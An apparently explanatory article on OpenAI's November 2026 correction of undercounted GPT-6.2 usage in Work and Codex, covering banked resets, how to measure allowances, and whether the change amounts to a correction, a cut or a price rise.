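OpenAI could test whether GPT-6.2 still allows more work by running the same ordinary Work and Codex tasks on all four models at the same effort, then publishing how many tasks each model finished and how much of a Plus allowance it used at the corrected rate. It has not published such a comparison. The claim is still likely to be true for Astra because its credit rates are lower. For Sol, it depends on the model using fewer tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol, which nobody has measured directly on everyday work.

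## What the free reset gives back

Along with the correction, OpenAI gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one free refill of their allowance, which The News International described as an apology. 杨 reported that subscribers do not have to use it straight away. Depending on when they use it, the refill can make up for about two weeks of the reduction on Astra or leave them with less usage than if they had not used it.

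### Banked, automatic and purchased resets

The November refill is a banked reset. The table compares it with OpenAI's other resets, using the definitions in its *How resets work in Codex*.

| Reset | Cost | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banked | Free | When the subscriber redeems it, before it expires |
| Automatic, or "global" | Free | When OpenAI applies it, with no action by the subscriber |
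| Purchased | Price shown at checkout | Immediately after payment |

OpenAI sells resets only to selected Plus and Pro accounts and generally doesn't refund them. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that a purchase brings the normal weekly allowance forward rather than adding a second one.

A reset refills a plan's existing allowance once, without raising its limits. By contrast, when OpenAI doubled the allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500, subscribers got more usage in every later week. A reset adds no credits, and subscribers cannot exchange it for cash.

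### What it restores and how to redeem it

A banked reset refills the monthly allowance on Go, both the five-hour and weekly allowances on Plus and Business Standard, and the weekly allowance on the three Pro plans. OpenAI does not list Business Premium, but that seat has only a weekly limit, so the reset presumably refills that. The reset does not affect the separate limits on image generation, file uploads and voice conversations in Chat.

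OpenAI's explanation of resets still refers to a "main Codex allowance" despite the merger of the ChatGPT and Codex limits, so it is unclear whether a reset redeemed in December also restores use in Chat.

凤凰网 reported that all subscribers on the four plans would get the reset. Under OpenAI's general terms, however, the company chooses who receives each offer, and being on the same plan as a recipient does not guarantee a reset. Its support staff will not add anyone who was left out.

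Subscribers can redeem the reset in the usage settings of the desktop app or the website, or by entering /usage in Codex's command-line version, but not in the mobile app. The usage settings allow it only if at least one of the allowances that the reset covers has less than 80% remaining. This stops people from wasting a reset on a nearly full allowance, but the protection is weak on plans with two limits. For example, a Plus subscriber who has used a quarter of the five-hour allowance can redeem the reset even if 95% of the weekly allowance is left.

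Subscribers can also let Codex redeem a reset for them, which it can do only when the five-hour or weekly allowance is down to 10% or less. That threshold doesn't depend on when the allowance next refreshes, so Codex could use the reset a few hours before the subscriber would have got a full allowance anyway.

### Why the timing matters

Redeeming a reset normally restarts the weekly period. If a subscriber's allowance was due to refresh on Friday and they redeem a reset on Tuesday, the next refresh comes on the following Tuesday, and the Friday refresh no longer happens. (The exception is a weekly allowance that is still at 100%, which keeps its old date.)

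For someone who uses up the allowance every week, the benefit is that this refill and all later ones arrive earlier. Let *e* be the number of days that have passed since the weekly period began, and *r* the fraction of the allowance that remains. Each refill arrives 7 − *e* days early, which is worth (7 − *e*) ÷ 7 of a weekly allowance. The subscriber gives up the remaining fraction, because the reset fills the allowance only to 100%. So, as a share of one weekly allowance:

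Lasting gain = (7 − e) ÷ 7 − r

A subscriber's net gain from the reset equals the share of the allowance already used minus the share of the week already gone. A subscriber who has used half of the allowance halfway through the week gains nothing, and one who has used less by then loses.

In August, a subscriber who was running low redeemed a reset, and their next refresh moved from the 8th to the 11th, according to the OpenAI forum thread *Weekly usage Resets Aug 11 (after banked reset)*, so three days of the week had passed. The subscriber would have gained 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, of a weekly allowance if they had nothing left, and 37% if they had 20% left.

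Another subscriber did worse in September. In the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, they said they ran out on a Saturday, about 37 hours before a scheduled refresh, and redeemed a reset to get through a lot of work. They gained at most 22% of a weekly allowance (37 ÷ 168 hours). They had expected to keep the Sunday refresh as well, and argued that "Full Reset" was a misleading name for starting the next week's allowance early. They said OpenAI had confirmed that it intended resets to work this way and had agreed to make the effect clearer before people redeem them.

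The formula gives an average over a long subscription. In the 57% case, the subscriber is one whole refill ahead of the old schedule for four days of every week and level with it for the other three. Whether they finish ahead depends on which day they cancel.

It also understates the value for people who rarely run out, though those who never reach a limit gain nothing from a reset. Suppose a subscriber normally uses 60% of the weekly allowance but has a project that needs 150% in one week. A reset supplies the missing 50%, and delaying later refreshes does no harm because the subscriber would not have used up those allowances.

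Plus subscribers may be tempted to redeem a reset at a bad time because of the five-hour limit. Someone who uses up a five-hour window on the third day, with 70% of the weekly allowance left, would get a new window within a few hours by waiting. If they normally use their full weekly allowance, they would lose 13% of one in the long run by redeeming a reset instead (57% − 70%).

### How long subscribers can wait

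Published reports of Sottiaux's offer don't say when the banked reset expires, but OpenAI shows the date in the subscriber's account. A participant in the August thread wrote that banked resets expire after 30 days. If that term applies to the November offer, a reset that arrived on 26 November expires on 26 December. However, OpenAI can set a different term for each offer and deliver the resets at different times.

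The expiry date is only the deadline for redeeming the reset. A subscriber who redeems it on the last day still gets a full new period to use the refilled allowance. OpenAI does not extend the deadline or replace resets that expire or are redeemed by accident.

Another advantage of waiting is that OpenAI may give everyone an automatic reset. A subscriber who has just redeemed a banked reset gets little from an automatic one, because the two do not add up to 200%. In OpenAI's example, someone who redeems a reset at 10:00 and uses 5% of the allowance gets only that 5% back from an automatic reset at 10:30. Had they waited, they would have got the whole refill from the automatic reset and still had the banked one.

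### The monthly allowance on Go

A reset can restore up to a month of included usage on Go, but at most a week on the other plans. OpenAI's examples of changed refresh dates cover only weekly periods, so they don't show whether redeeming a reset also restarts Go's monthly period. If it does, the formula for a 30-day month is (30 − e) ÷ 30 − r, and a subscriber who runs out after ten days would gain 67% of a monthly allowance. If the monthly refresh date stays the same, that subscriber would gain a full allowance.

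The reset is worth more on Go than on Plus when measured by subscription price, although Plus costs two and a half times as much. A week of Plus costs about $4.60, so a 57% gain is worth $2.63, while 57% of a month of Go is worth $4.57. The reset also matters more on Go because OpenAI doesn't sell resets to Go subscribers and sells credits to only a few of them.

### The reset against the correction

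Someone who uses the full allowance every week now gets less work from it than in launch week. The weekly loss equals 40% of a corrected weekly allowance on Astra, or 25% on Sol. Dividing the gain from the reset by this loss gives the number of weeks the reset makes up for.

| When the subscriber redeems the reset | Gain | Covers the loss on Astra for | Covers the loss on Sol for |
|---|---|---|---|
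| After three days, with nothing left | 57% | 10 days | 16 days |
| After three days, with 20% left | 37% | 6.5 days | 10.4 days |
| 37 hours before a refresh, with nothing left | 22% | 3.9 days | 6.2 days |

A Pro subscriber who used the whole week's allowance in a day and redeemed the reset immediately would gain 86%, enough for 15 days on Astra. After that, the allowance would still cover less work each week than it did in launch week.

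This takes launch week as the baseline, and the obvious reply is that subscribers were never meant to have that much usage. They paid nothing extra for it, and OpenAI is not taking it back. On this view, subscribers have lost nothing, and one who used up the allowance on Astra in launch week has gained 40% of a weekly allowance from the error, plus whatever the reset adds.

### Fast mode for Business

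Along with the reset, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI would waive the Fast mode surcharge for business subscribers until 31 December, according to 杨. The waiver may be worth more to them than the reset.

This outweighs the correction for a team that already worked in Fast mode, which normally uses 2.5 times as much of the allowance. If OpenAI undercounted Fast requests by the same proportion as others, an allowance now covers 79% more Astra work in Fast mode than in launch week (2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.79), and twice as much Sol work. This lasts about five weeks. A team that worked at Standard speed gets faster answers but no additional work from its allowance, and its members may reach the five-hour limit sooner because they spend less time waiting between requests.

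### Earlier resets

OpenAI introduced banked resets on 12 June 2026 and gave one to subscribers on each of the same four plans, according to a post reproduced in *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex (bank rate limit resets)*. Until then, it had refilled everyone's allowance when it chose, and people who planned their usage closely had complained that this could leave them with less. Plus and Pro subscribers could also earn resets until 24 June by referring friends to Codex.

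Automatic resets continued, and so did complaints about them. In the July thread *The “Free” Non-Banked Codex Reset May Have Reduced My Total Usage*, a subscriber with 77% of the weekly allowance left described a reset that moved the next refresh from 19 to 21 July. By the formula, a subscriber loses about 6% of a weekly allowance in the long run from such a reset. But this subscription was due to end on 10 August, and the reset moved the 9 August refresh to 11 August. The subscriber therefore got no more refills than on the old schedule and lost the unused 77%, assuming they could have used a full allowance in the last day or so of the subscription.

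A Pro subscriber in the same thread estimated that a two-day delay had cost €46 of a €230 monthly fee. That estimate treats the delay as the loss of a whole weekly allowance. With 98% of the allowance left at the reset, the formula gives a loss of 27% of a weekly allowance, or about €14, and only for someone who would have used all of it. OpenAI staff replied that the company had fixed the problem and asked anyone whose refresh date still moved to contact support. However, OpenAI's current help page describes moved dates as a normal effect of both banked and automatic resets.

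OpenAI has also used resets to celebrate growth. It gave out a banked reset when Codex and Work reached 7 million active users, according to the forum post *Banked Reset Not Received on My Account*. At 8 million, it issued an automatic reset instead. Some people may have missed that one because, according to a reply in *ChatGPT Business account did not receive the Codex 8M-user hard reset*, it does not appear as a saved reset and new usage can quickly hide the refill. The closest precedent for November came in September, when OpenAI gave resets to subscribers waiting for GPT-6 Astra.

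## What subscribers can check for themselves

Subscribers can see how much of an allowance is left and when it refreshes, but not how large it is or how fast each model uses it. If the weekly balance fell from 80% to 79% after an Astra task in launch week, the subscriber could not tell whether the task should have used 1% or 1.4%.

The table lists the places where someone on Plus or Pro can look.

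| Where to look | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Settings → Usage | Percentage left, next refresh, credit balance |
| /status, typed in Codex | Current limits and reset times |
| /usage, typed in Codex's command-line version | Tokens used by day, by week and in total |
| Session files on the user's computer | Tokens used in each turn |

OpenAI introduced the /usage command in June. Until then, /status gave only the current session's running total, and people who wanted a longer history in the terminal relied on outside tools, according to the *Codex CLI v0.140.0 Stable Release Guide* (2026). They could also open OpenAI's dashboard in a browser, as Nishimura (2026) notes in *Check token usage from the terminal with /usage*. In the Codex extension for code editors, /status also shows how much of the model's context the conversation takes up, according to OpenAI's *Codex IDE extension slash commands*.

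The session files give the most detail. Codex saves a running token total in them as it works. The free tool ccusage subtracts each total from the next to find how many tokens a single turn used, as its *Codex CLI Overview (Beta)* explains. Neither the files nor the commands convert tokens into percentage points of an allowance.

Members of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces that pay in credits can also see the credits each Work or Codex chat has used, and can group their history by model, reasoning level and speed, according to OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop*. These chat totals are estimates and may leave out helper agents, image generation and background activity, all of which can still count towards a limit.

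### Why the undercount was hard to notice

The accidental 29% discount on Astra was small compared with the variation between tasks. OpenAI's estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra on Plus is 6 to 50 messages per five-hour window, so one message can use eight times as much of the allowance as another. The models were also new, and OpenAI had said at launch that people would get more done within their limits, so anyone whose allowance lasted unusually long had good reason to attribute that to the model.

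Token records show how much text the model processed. They could have been accurate throughout launch week while OpenAI deducted too little for that text. To detect the error from these records, a subscriber would also have had to know how many percentage points those tokens should have used.

Nobody outside OpenAI can fully confirm the correction. Subscribers with good records from before and after the fix could show that deductions on Astra rose by 40%, but not that the new rate is the one OpenAI had intended from the start, because OpenAI never published that rate. They also couldn't tell a higher rate from a smaller allowance by looking at percentages. If a task that used 1% now uses 1.4%, OpenAI may be counting it at 1.4 times the old rate or may have cut the allowance by 29%.

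Subscribers who think a count is wrong can ask OpenAI to investigate. The company asks for a screenshot, the reset time shown, the model, and when the problem happened, including the time zone. Its support staff do not reset limits.

### What subscribers have measured

A forum user called Dialogue tried to measure the change by running two Astra threads at the same time on 25 November and again on 26 November. The weekly balance fell by about 10 percentage points in the first session and nearly 20 in the second.

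That is almost double, well above a 40% increase, but the prompts were different, and Astra reasons longer on some problems than others. If the second session involved 1.4 times as much work as the first, a 40% higher rate would explain the rest (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Late deductions could also have distorted the result. If 3 points from the first session were not deducted until the second day, the true drops were 13 and about 16 points, an increase of roughly 23%.

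The timing is a bigger problem. If the fix was already in place when OpenAI sent its first email, as Gupta understood, and Dialogue started later that day, both sessions ran at the corrected rate and the correction doesn't explain the difference between them. Dialogue's figures are therefore consistent with an increase of 40%, a larger increase or no increase.

The Reddit complaint about the seven minutes is even harder to interpret because it includes no token count or launch-week figure for comparison.

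Subscribers have caught a much larger error in the other direction. In the forum thread *Abnormal Codex Pro weekly usage metering after allowance refresh*, a Pro subscriber using GPT-5.5 and older models reported that a week's allowance normally lasted several thousand exchanges, but that after one refresh about 70% was gone by the second day. The dashboard showed only about 121 exchanges for one of those days. Even if a normal week had been 2,000 exchanges, two such days should have used about 12%. The subscriber said support staff had suggested checking the browser, cache and VPN. A reply later confirmed a fault, and another announced a fix and a reset for everyone.

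A rough count of exchanges was enough to detect a discrepancy of that size, but would not have detected a 29% discount. Subscribers also have less reason to investigate an allowance that lasts too long.

### A test that could measure the change

A subscriber could test the change by running the same task before and after it, each time in a new thread, on an identical copy of the files, and with the same model, reasoning level and speed. The task should run on the subscriber's own computer, because OpenAI says cloud tasks may use more of the allowance than local messages. Nothing else should use the allowance during either run, including Work, scheduled tasks and other devices. The subscriber would note the balance at the start of each run, note it again after waiting for late deductions, and take the token counts from the session files.

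The token counts would still vary between runs, because the model writes a different answer each time and more of the input may be cached in later runs. To adjust for this, the tester can use the rate card to convert each run's tokens to credits, then compare the percentage points deducted per credit. This works only if OpenAI weights the three token classes in roughly the same proportions for allowances as for credits. Repeating the test with a second task that has much more cached input would help check that.

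The total deduction also has to be large, because when a balance is shown in whole percentage points, the drop between two readings can be off by almost a point in either direction. The table shows what a tester could conclude if the true increase were 40%.

| Drop before the fix | Drop after the fix | Increase consistent with the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7 points | 0% to 100% |
| 10 points | 14 points | 18% to 67% |
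| 20 points | 28 points | 29% to 53% |
| 50 points | 70 points | 35% to 45% |

A 20-point drop before the fix would be enough to rule out both no change and the 67% increase implied by the other reading of "40% faster". With the hypothetical weekly allowance of 2,200 credits, the tester would have to run the 22-credit example task 28 times to produce that drop. Subscribers with a five-hour limit could watch that balance instead and need fewer runs, because the same task uses a larger share of a smaller allowance.

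It is too late to run the first half of this test, so only someone who wrote down their balances in launch week and still has the session files can make the comparison. A test today would still provide a baseline for the next change. In the example, 28 runs are worth 616 credits and lower the balance by 28 points, which implies an allowance of 2,200 credits (616 ÷ 0.28), or between about 2,120 and 2,280 after allowing for rounding. If the same test gave 1,600 a month later, the subscriber would know the plan covered less work.

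### Whether OpenAI should publish the allowances

Some subscribers were asking for a published conversion months before the November error. In *Paying for ChatGPT Plus Just to Be Locked Out* (2026), a forum post from May, a user argued that Codex charges in tokens but shows limits in hours, and that OpenAI doesn't publish how one converts to the other. Gupta makes the same case for businesses, which have to decide how many seats to buy without knowing how much work a seat covers. Stegmüller, in *KI-Abos*, reported the correction under a German headline that called OpenAI opaque, and TechRadar reported that users were calling for more transparency about how OpenAI calculates usage.

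A published figure for the weekly allowance would also have made the launch-week error easier to find. If OpenAI had said that the allowance was worth 2,200 credits, a subscriber who used 616 credits' worth of tokens and lost 20 percentage points instead of 28 could have seen that something was wrong. The figure would have to be in credits or come with a weight for each class of token, because one Astra output token counts for as many credits as 100 cached tokens.

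OpenAI has publicly argued for having limits and being able to change them, but not for keeping their size private. In its February post, the company said rate limits help smooth demand and ensure fair access. When it brought back the five-hour limit on Plus in August, Sottiaux said the limit would help manage computing resources, according to Android Authority. He added that Plus subscribers, many of them casual or new users, often exceeded their weekly limit by accident.

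Demand can change quickly. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that OpenAI paused new sign-ups for the plan in September because GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems. The best argument for keeping allowances flexible is that customers would treat a published allowance as a promise, so in the next surge OpenAI would have to cut it openly or turn more people away. OpenAI can also reasonably argue against promising a number of messages, since usage varies with the task, model and settings.

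The second argument doesn't apply to credits, which already take the model and the amount of text into account. The first is a reason to let OpenAI change an allowance, but OpenAI could still do that if it published the current figure with a date, as it does with credit rates. The remaining drawback for OpenAI is that customers would notice every cut to the allowance.

### The shared limit announced for December

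OpenAI is extending the allowance for Work and Codex to cover Chat. The change applies to Plus, Pro and Business from December, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, which does not mention Go or Enterprise. OpenAI will measure use in tokens, and everything except Instant chat will draw on the allowance.

The change has begun, but probably not for everyone. *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI started on Tuesday 24 November with a small group of Pro subscribers. On 1 December, TechRadar wrote as if the shared limit already applied across all three plans, but *OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits* (Faisal, 2026) described the rollout as still widening that day. In early December, OpenAI's page for Business plans still described the change in the future tense. A gradual rollout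 would explain all of this. Subscribers can check their own accounts by sending a few long messages to Sol in Chat, with nothing else running, and seeing whether the balance for Work and Codex falls.

OpenAI has not published the size of the shared allowance, as Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*. The company expects that most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that a small fraction of the heaviest users may reach their limits sooner, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says heavy ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner*. Subscribers can't work out in advance which group they will be in without the old and new allowances in the same unit.

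Sottiaux also announced an automatic reset for paid accounts at about 4 p.m. Pacific time on 2 December. The reset gives people a full balance during the changeover but spoils any measurement that spans it.

A counting error will affect more of a subscriber's work once the limit is shared. Suppose a subscriber normally uses the full weekly allowance, 70% of it on Astra in Codex and 30% on Sol in Chat, and OpenAI overcounts Astra by 40%. Deductions rise to 1.28 times normal (0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3), so the allowance runs out after about five and a half days. The subscriber then loses both Codex and Chat, apart from Instant, for the rest of the week. With separate limits, the same error would not have affected Chat.

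Errors in Chat will also be harder to catch. Subscribers could check a message limit by counting the messages they sent, but they can't count tokens that way. Anyone who wants to test Codex will have to stop using most of Chat until the test is over.

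## Whether the change is a correction, a cut or a price rise

OpenAI presented the change as fixing a mistake, but a subscriber whose allowance now runs out sooner might call it a cut or a price rise. It is a correction if OpenAI set a rate, mistakenly deducted less, and then went back to the set rate. It is a cut if the same fee buys less work than before, and a price rise if the same work costs more money.

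The change can be both a correction and a cut, because "correction" describes why OpenAI changed the rate, while "cut" and "price rise" describe what subscribers get for their money. Loupia reported in a single headline that OpenAI was correcting an error and reducing readers' quotas.

### The argument that it is a correction

Calling the change a correction is fully accurate only if OpenAI chose a rate for GPT-6.2 before launch, accidentally deducted less than that, and then raised the deduction to the chosen rate and no higher. Defenders of the change would add that OpenAI never promised anyone the lower rate.

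In its first email, OpenAI told subscribers that some requests had used less of the allowance "than intended", which supports the claim of an accident. This is the company's own account, but some circumstances fit it. OpenAI had published credit rates for both models by the middle of launch week and has not changed them since, so it had already decided at least how many credits GPT-6.2 should use. The low rate also doesn't resemble OpenAI's promotions, which usually come with an announcement and an end date. For example, the Ultrafast discount on credits runs until 28 February 2027, and free Fast mode for Business runs until 31 December.

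It is harder to judge whether OpenAI went back to the intended rate or overshot it. If it had meant to deduct 30% more for Astra than it did in launch week, but raised deductions by 40%, the new rate would be about 8% above the intended one (1.4 ÷ 1.3), and that excess would be a cut rather than a correction. There is no sign that this happened, but subscribers couldn't detect it if it had.

OpenAI doesn't promise subscribers a fixed amount of work. In May, it said on its pricing page that the number of Codex messages a subscriber can send varies with the model and the task. When it launched GPT-6.2, it said people could do more within their limits, but it was comparing the new models with older ones and gave no number.

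Subscribers can only learn what a plan includes by using it, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of the allowance. In launch week, the percentages on their screens were the best information they had. This is a good reason to take their complaints seriously, but it doesn't show that the change was a cut or a price rise rather than a correction, since OpenAI could have misled them through an honest mistake.

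### The argument that it is a cut or a price rise

The subscription fee hasn't changed, but OpenAI acknowledges that the same work now uses more of the allowance. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance on Astra gets 29% fewer tasks for the same fee than in launch week, which is equivalent to paying 40% more per task. "Cut" and "price rise" both describe this loss, but "cut" is the more natural word because the fee hasn't gone up.

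People can dispute the baseline. The table uses OpenAI's message estimates for Astra, on the assumption that they already reflect the corrected rate. Its example is a subscriber who used to get 100 messages from GPT-6 Astra.

| Baseline | Messages then | Messages now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 115 | 15% more |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in launch week | 161 | 115 | 29% fewer |
| GPT-6.2 Astra at the rate OpenAI says it intended | 115 | 115 | None |

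On these numbers, the subscriber now gets fewer messages than in launch week but more than in early November. If OpenAI's estimates instead reflect the launch-week rate, the subscriber now gets about 82 messages, a cut from both GPT-6 Astra and launch week. The case against calling the change a cut therefore depends partly on whether GPT-6.2 allows more work than the older models, which is likely for Astra and less certain for Sol.

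The older models are the right baseline for judging whether ChatGPT has become worse value this autumn, but launch week is the right one for a subscriber planning next week's work from last week's experience, even though OpenAI counted usage incorrectly that week.

When a petrol station repairs a pump that counted too few litres, drivers pay more to fill the tank, but few would say that the price of petrol had risen, because the posted price per litre hasn't changed. Credits work the same way, since OpenAI publishes their rates. It publishes no rate for included use, so subscribers have only OpenAI's word that it fixed a counting error rather than raised the price.

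### Three customers

The descriptions fit some customers better than others, depending on what OpenAI had promised them, what they relied on and what they lost.

For a subscriber who joined before 17 November, "correction" is a fair description of the whole episode. They bought a plan for the older models and can't have relied on a rate that didn't exist yet, so any extra work they got done in launch week was a bonus. They are worse off than before the launch only if GPT-6.2 allows less work than its predecessor. Even then, they can go back to the older model for as long as OpenAI offers it, because the correction didn't affect other models.

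A person who bought a plan during launch week, after seeing how far the allowance went, has a stronger complaint. The British subscriber who paid £500 for a Pro plan might be an example, but Gupta doesn't report when they bought it or whether the launch-week rate influenced them. When the email arrived on 25 November, their next weekly refresh was four days away, so their current week had begun around 22 November. They could have subscribed that day or in an earlier week.

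Suppose a Plus subscriber used Astra heavily for three days, worked out that Pro 100 would just cover their needs, and upgraded on 20 November. OpenAI hadn't promised them that amount of work, but they had relied on the balance it showed them, from which it had deducted too little. From 25 November, the plan covers 71% of the work they bought it for. Over the remaining 25 days of their first month, they fall short by 1.4 weekly allowances (25 ÷ 7 × 0.4), and the free reset can restore at most one.

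A longer trial in launch week would have misled the buyer just as much, though OpenAI could answer that three days is a short trial given how much usage varies between tasks. The buyer can cancel or change plans after the first month, which limits the loss from the error. A refund for people who bought or upgraded between 17 and 25 November would have addressed that loss directly, but the accounts of Sottiaux's post mention only the reset.

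The effect on buyers of credits depends on whether they also have an allowance. An Enterprise workspace that pays for everything in credits lost nothing, because it relied on published rates and OpenAI kept to them. In launch week it paid the full rate while Plus and Pro subscribers were accidentally getting Astra at a 29% discount. Their discount didn't raise the workspace's bill, though the difference may seem unfair.

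The change is closest to a literal price rise for Plus or Pro subscribers who buy credits after using up their allowance. Each credit still buys as much as it did, but their bills are higher. The 880 extra credits a week in the earlier example would cost about $35 at 4 cents each, which the subscriber didn't have to spend in launch week.

### How the press and subscribers reacted

Most coverage accepted OpenAI's explanation and put the effect on subscribers in the headline. *OpenAI korrigiert Abrechnungsfehler* (2026), from the German technology site heise online, is among the most neutral reports. It says that OpenAI had counted usage too low and that paying users would now reach their limits considerably sooner. A Korean site quoted by Gupta called the change a "normalisation" of usage and added in brackets that it was for the worse.

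Barlow's sharper headline announced that the GPT-6.2 "honeymoon is over", and the article was introduced with the question "Too little, too late?" The word "honeymoon" suits a correction quite well, since people expect a honeymoon to end, but it also makes launch week the baseline. So does any headline that leads with the 40%, because that figure compares the new rate with launch week. Sottiaux instead compared GPT-6.2 with the older models, claiming that it still goes further than they do, but readers who stopped at the headline would have missed this.

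In the press, The News International called the reset an apology, while 杨 called it compensation. Compensation suggests that subscribers had lost something they were entitled to. By OpenAI's account they hadn't, so the reset is better described as a goodwill gesture.

Many subscribers cared less about what the change was called than about how much usage they had left. According to Gupta, almost every reply to the email raised that question. He thought the line that "did the damage" was OpenAI's assurance that the subscription price was not changing. The assurance was true, but people wanted to know how much work that price would now buy, which OpenAI left out of the email. The email went out shortly before American Thanksgiving, and Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, shared it on X with the caption "Happy Thanksgiving".

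OpenAI also has defenders among its users. In August, before GPT-6.2, one participant in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* argued that OpenAI has costs to cover and is trying to keep ChatGPT available to everyone until it can get more computing power and electricity. They recommended the API to professionals who need something more stable. This is a reasonable defence of tight limits, but it would apply equally to a deliberate cut, so it doesn't help show whether November's change was one.

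### Whether the low rate was a lure

A much more serious charge would be that OpenAI set the rate low on purpose to win good reviews and new subscribers, then raised it once those subscribers had signed up. Gupta, Faisal and 杨 all describe the low rate as a mistake. But some subscribers had already suspected OpenAI of adjusting usage deliberately, and they might extend that suspicion to launch week.

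In autumn 2025, people in the forum thread *Pro plan* reported reaching their Codex limits within a day or two of an update. One asked whether OpenAI was intentionally pushing them towards Claude, Anthropic's rival model. Another wrote, "I hope this is a bug and not an intentional change." In the August 2026 thread *Codex limits spark frustration among subscribers*, a subscriber was convinced that the same work had begun to use more of the allowance, and noted that complaints had become more visible after news that OpenAI would sell resets. Someone there also warned of the "slow shrinkflation of tokens", meaning that customers get less for the same price.

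These people suspected OpenAI of deducting too much. A lure would have required it to deduct too little at first. OpenAI had a possible motive to do so, because its launch claim that people could do more within their limits looked most convincing in the week when usage was deducted at the lowest rate. But a motive is weak evidence. Internal messages or settings could show that staff chose the low rate, and a series of launches that each began with an unannounced low rate would also be suspicious. No evidence of either kind is public.

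The known facts make an accident more likely than a deliberate discount. A hidden discount is a poor way to attract customers, especially when they see only a percentage and can't easily tell a generous rate from an efficient model. OpenAI also had reason to avoid encouraging heavy use, because it had paused sign-ups for its $200 plan in September when GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems. It also published the size of the undercount, even though nobody outside the company could have measured it with any confidence.

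It is harder to rule out that OpenAI made an honest mistake, noticed it early in the week and was slow to fix it. A delay of a few days could simply mean that engineers were testing the fix, but it would also have kept the rate low while people were reviewing the models and choosing plans. OpenAI hasn't disclosed when it found the error, and publishing that date would show whether there was a delay.

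Customers of other companies also struggle to tell a bug from a deliberate change. In a Google forum thread, *AI Credits draining 10x faster than usual today*, people asked whether a sudden rise in credit use was a bug or a pricing change. One estimated that they could now do about a twentieth as much as before, and wrote that Google's team had told them this was intended behaviour. If that report is accurate, Google's customers experienced a far larger drop than OpenAI's did, and it wasn't a correction.

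### Earlier counting and billing errors

Most of the known errors of this kind went against the customer.

| When | Service | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Codex cloud tasks | Faulty tracking of usage, after complaints of excessive deductions | Fix, and $200 in credits for affected plans |
| March 2026 | Codex | Allowances ran down too fast | Fix |
| April 2026 | Google's Gemini API | Customers' bills were too high | Emails to those affected, and corrected bills |
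| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 in Work and Codex | Allowances ran down too slowly | Fix, no charge for past use, and a free reset |

The 2025 credits were the most generous response. In *Codex using up MASSIVE credits*, a subscriber complained that eight requests had used up a five-hour limit and 850 credits, worth $34 at 4 cents each. OpenAI later announced there that it had fixed several problems with tracking cloud tasks, and gave every Plus and Pro user who had run one in the previous month $200 in credits, equal to the price of ten months of Plus today.

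The November reset is worth at most about $4.60 to a Plus subscriber. It is also less flexible than credits under the terms in OpenAI's *How banked Codex resets work*. The difference is reasonable if subscribers in 2025 had lost usage they paid for, while those in November had received extra usage.

Google could be more exact because it charges for the Gemini API in money. In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), it told customers that it was identifying everyone affected and correcting their bills. It was also investigating why customers' spending caps had failed to stop the overcharge. The cap failure was arguably the worse fault, because customers had no other way to protect themselves from the error.

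A company that treated both kinds of error alike would refund overcounts and charge for undercounts, so that each customer ended up where a correct count would have left them. OpenAI did not charge for the undercount in November, and there is a good argument for treating the two errors differently. Suppose a subscriber saw 60% of the allowance left in launch week and ran an optional task on Astra. A correct count would have shown 44%, and they might have saved it for something more important. Charging them later would penalize them for a choice they made based on OpenAI's error.

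An overcount can do harm that a later refund doesn't repair, because people may stop work or buy credits they didn't need. The response to a problem in March 2026 therefore looks weak. The incident's ID number dates it to 6 March. OpenAI warned on its status page that some users might reach their limits "sooner than intended", and later marked the problem as resolved without mentioning compensation. Subscribers may still have been compensated, because the Codex team used to reset everyone's weekly limits whenever it fixed a major bug, according to *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex* (VeitB, 2026).
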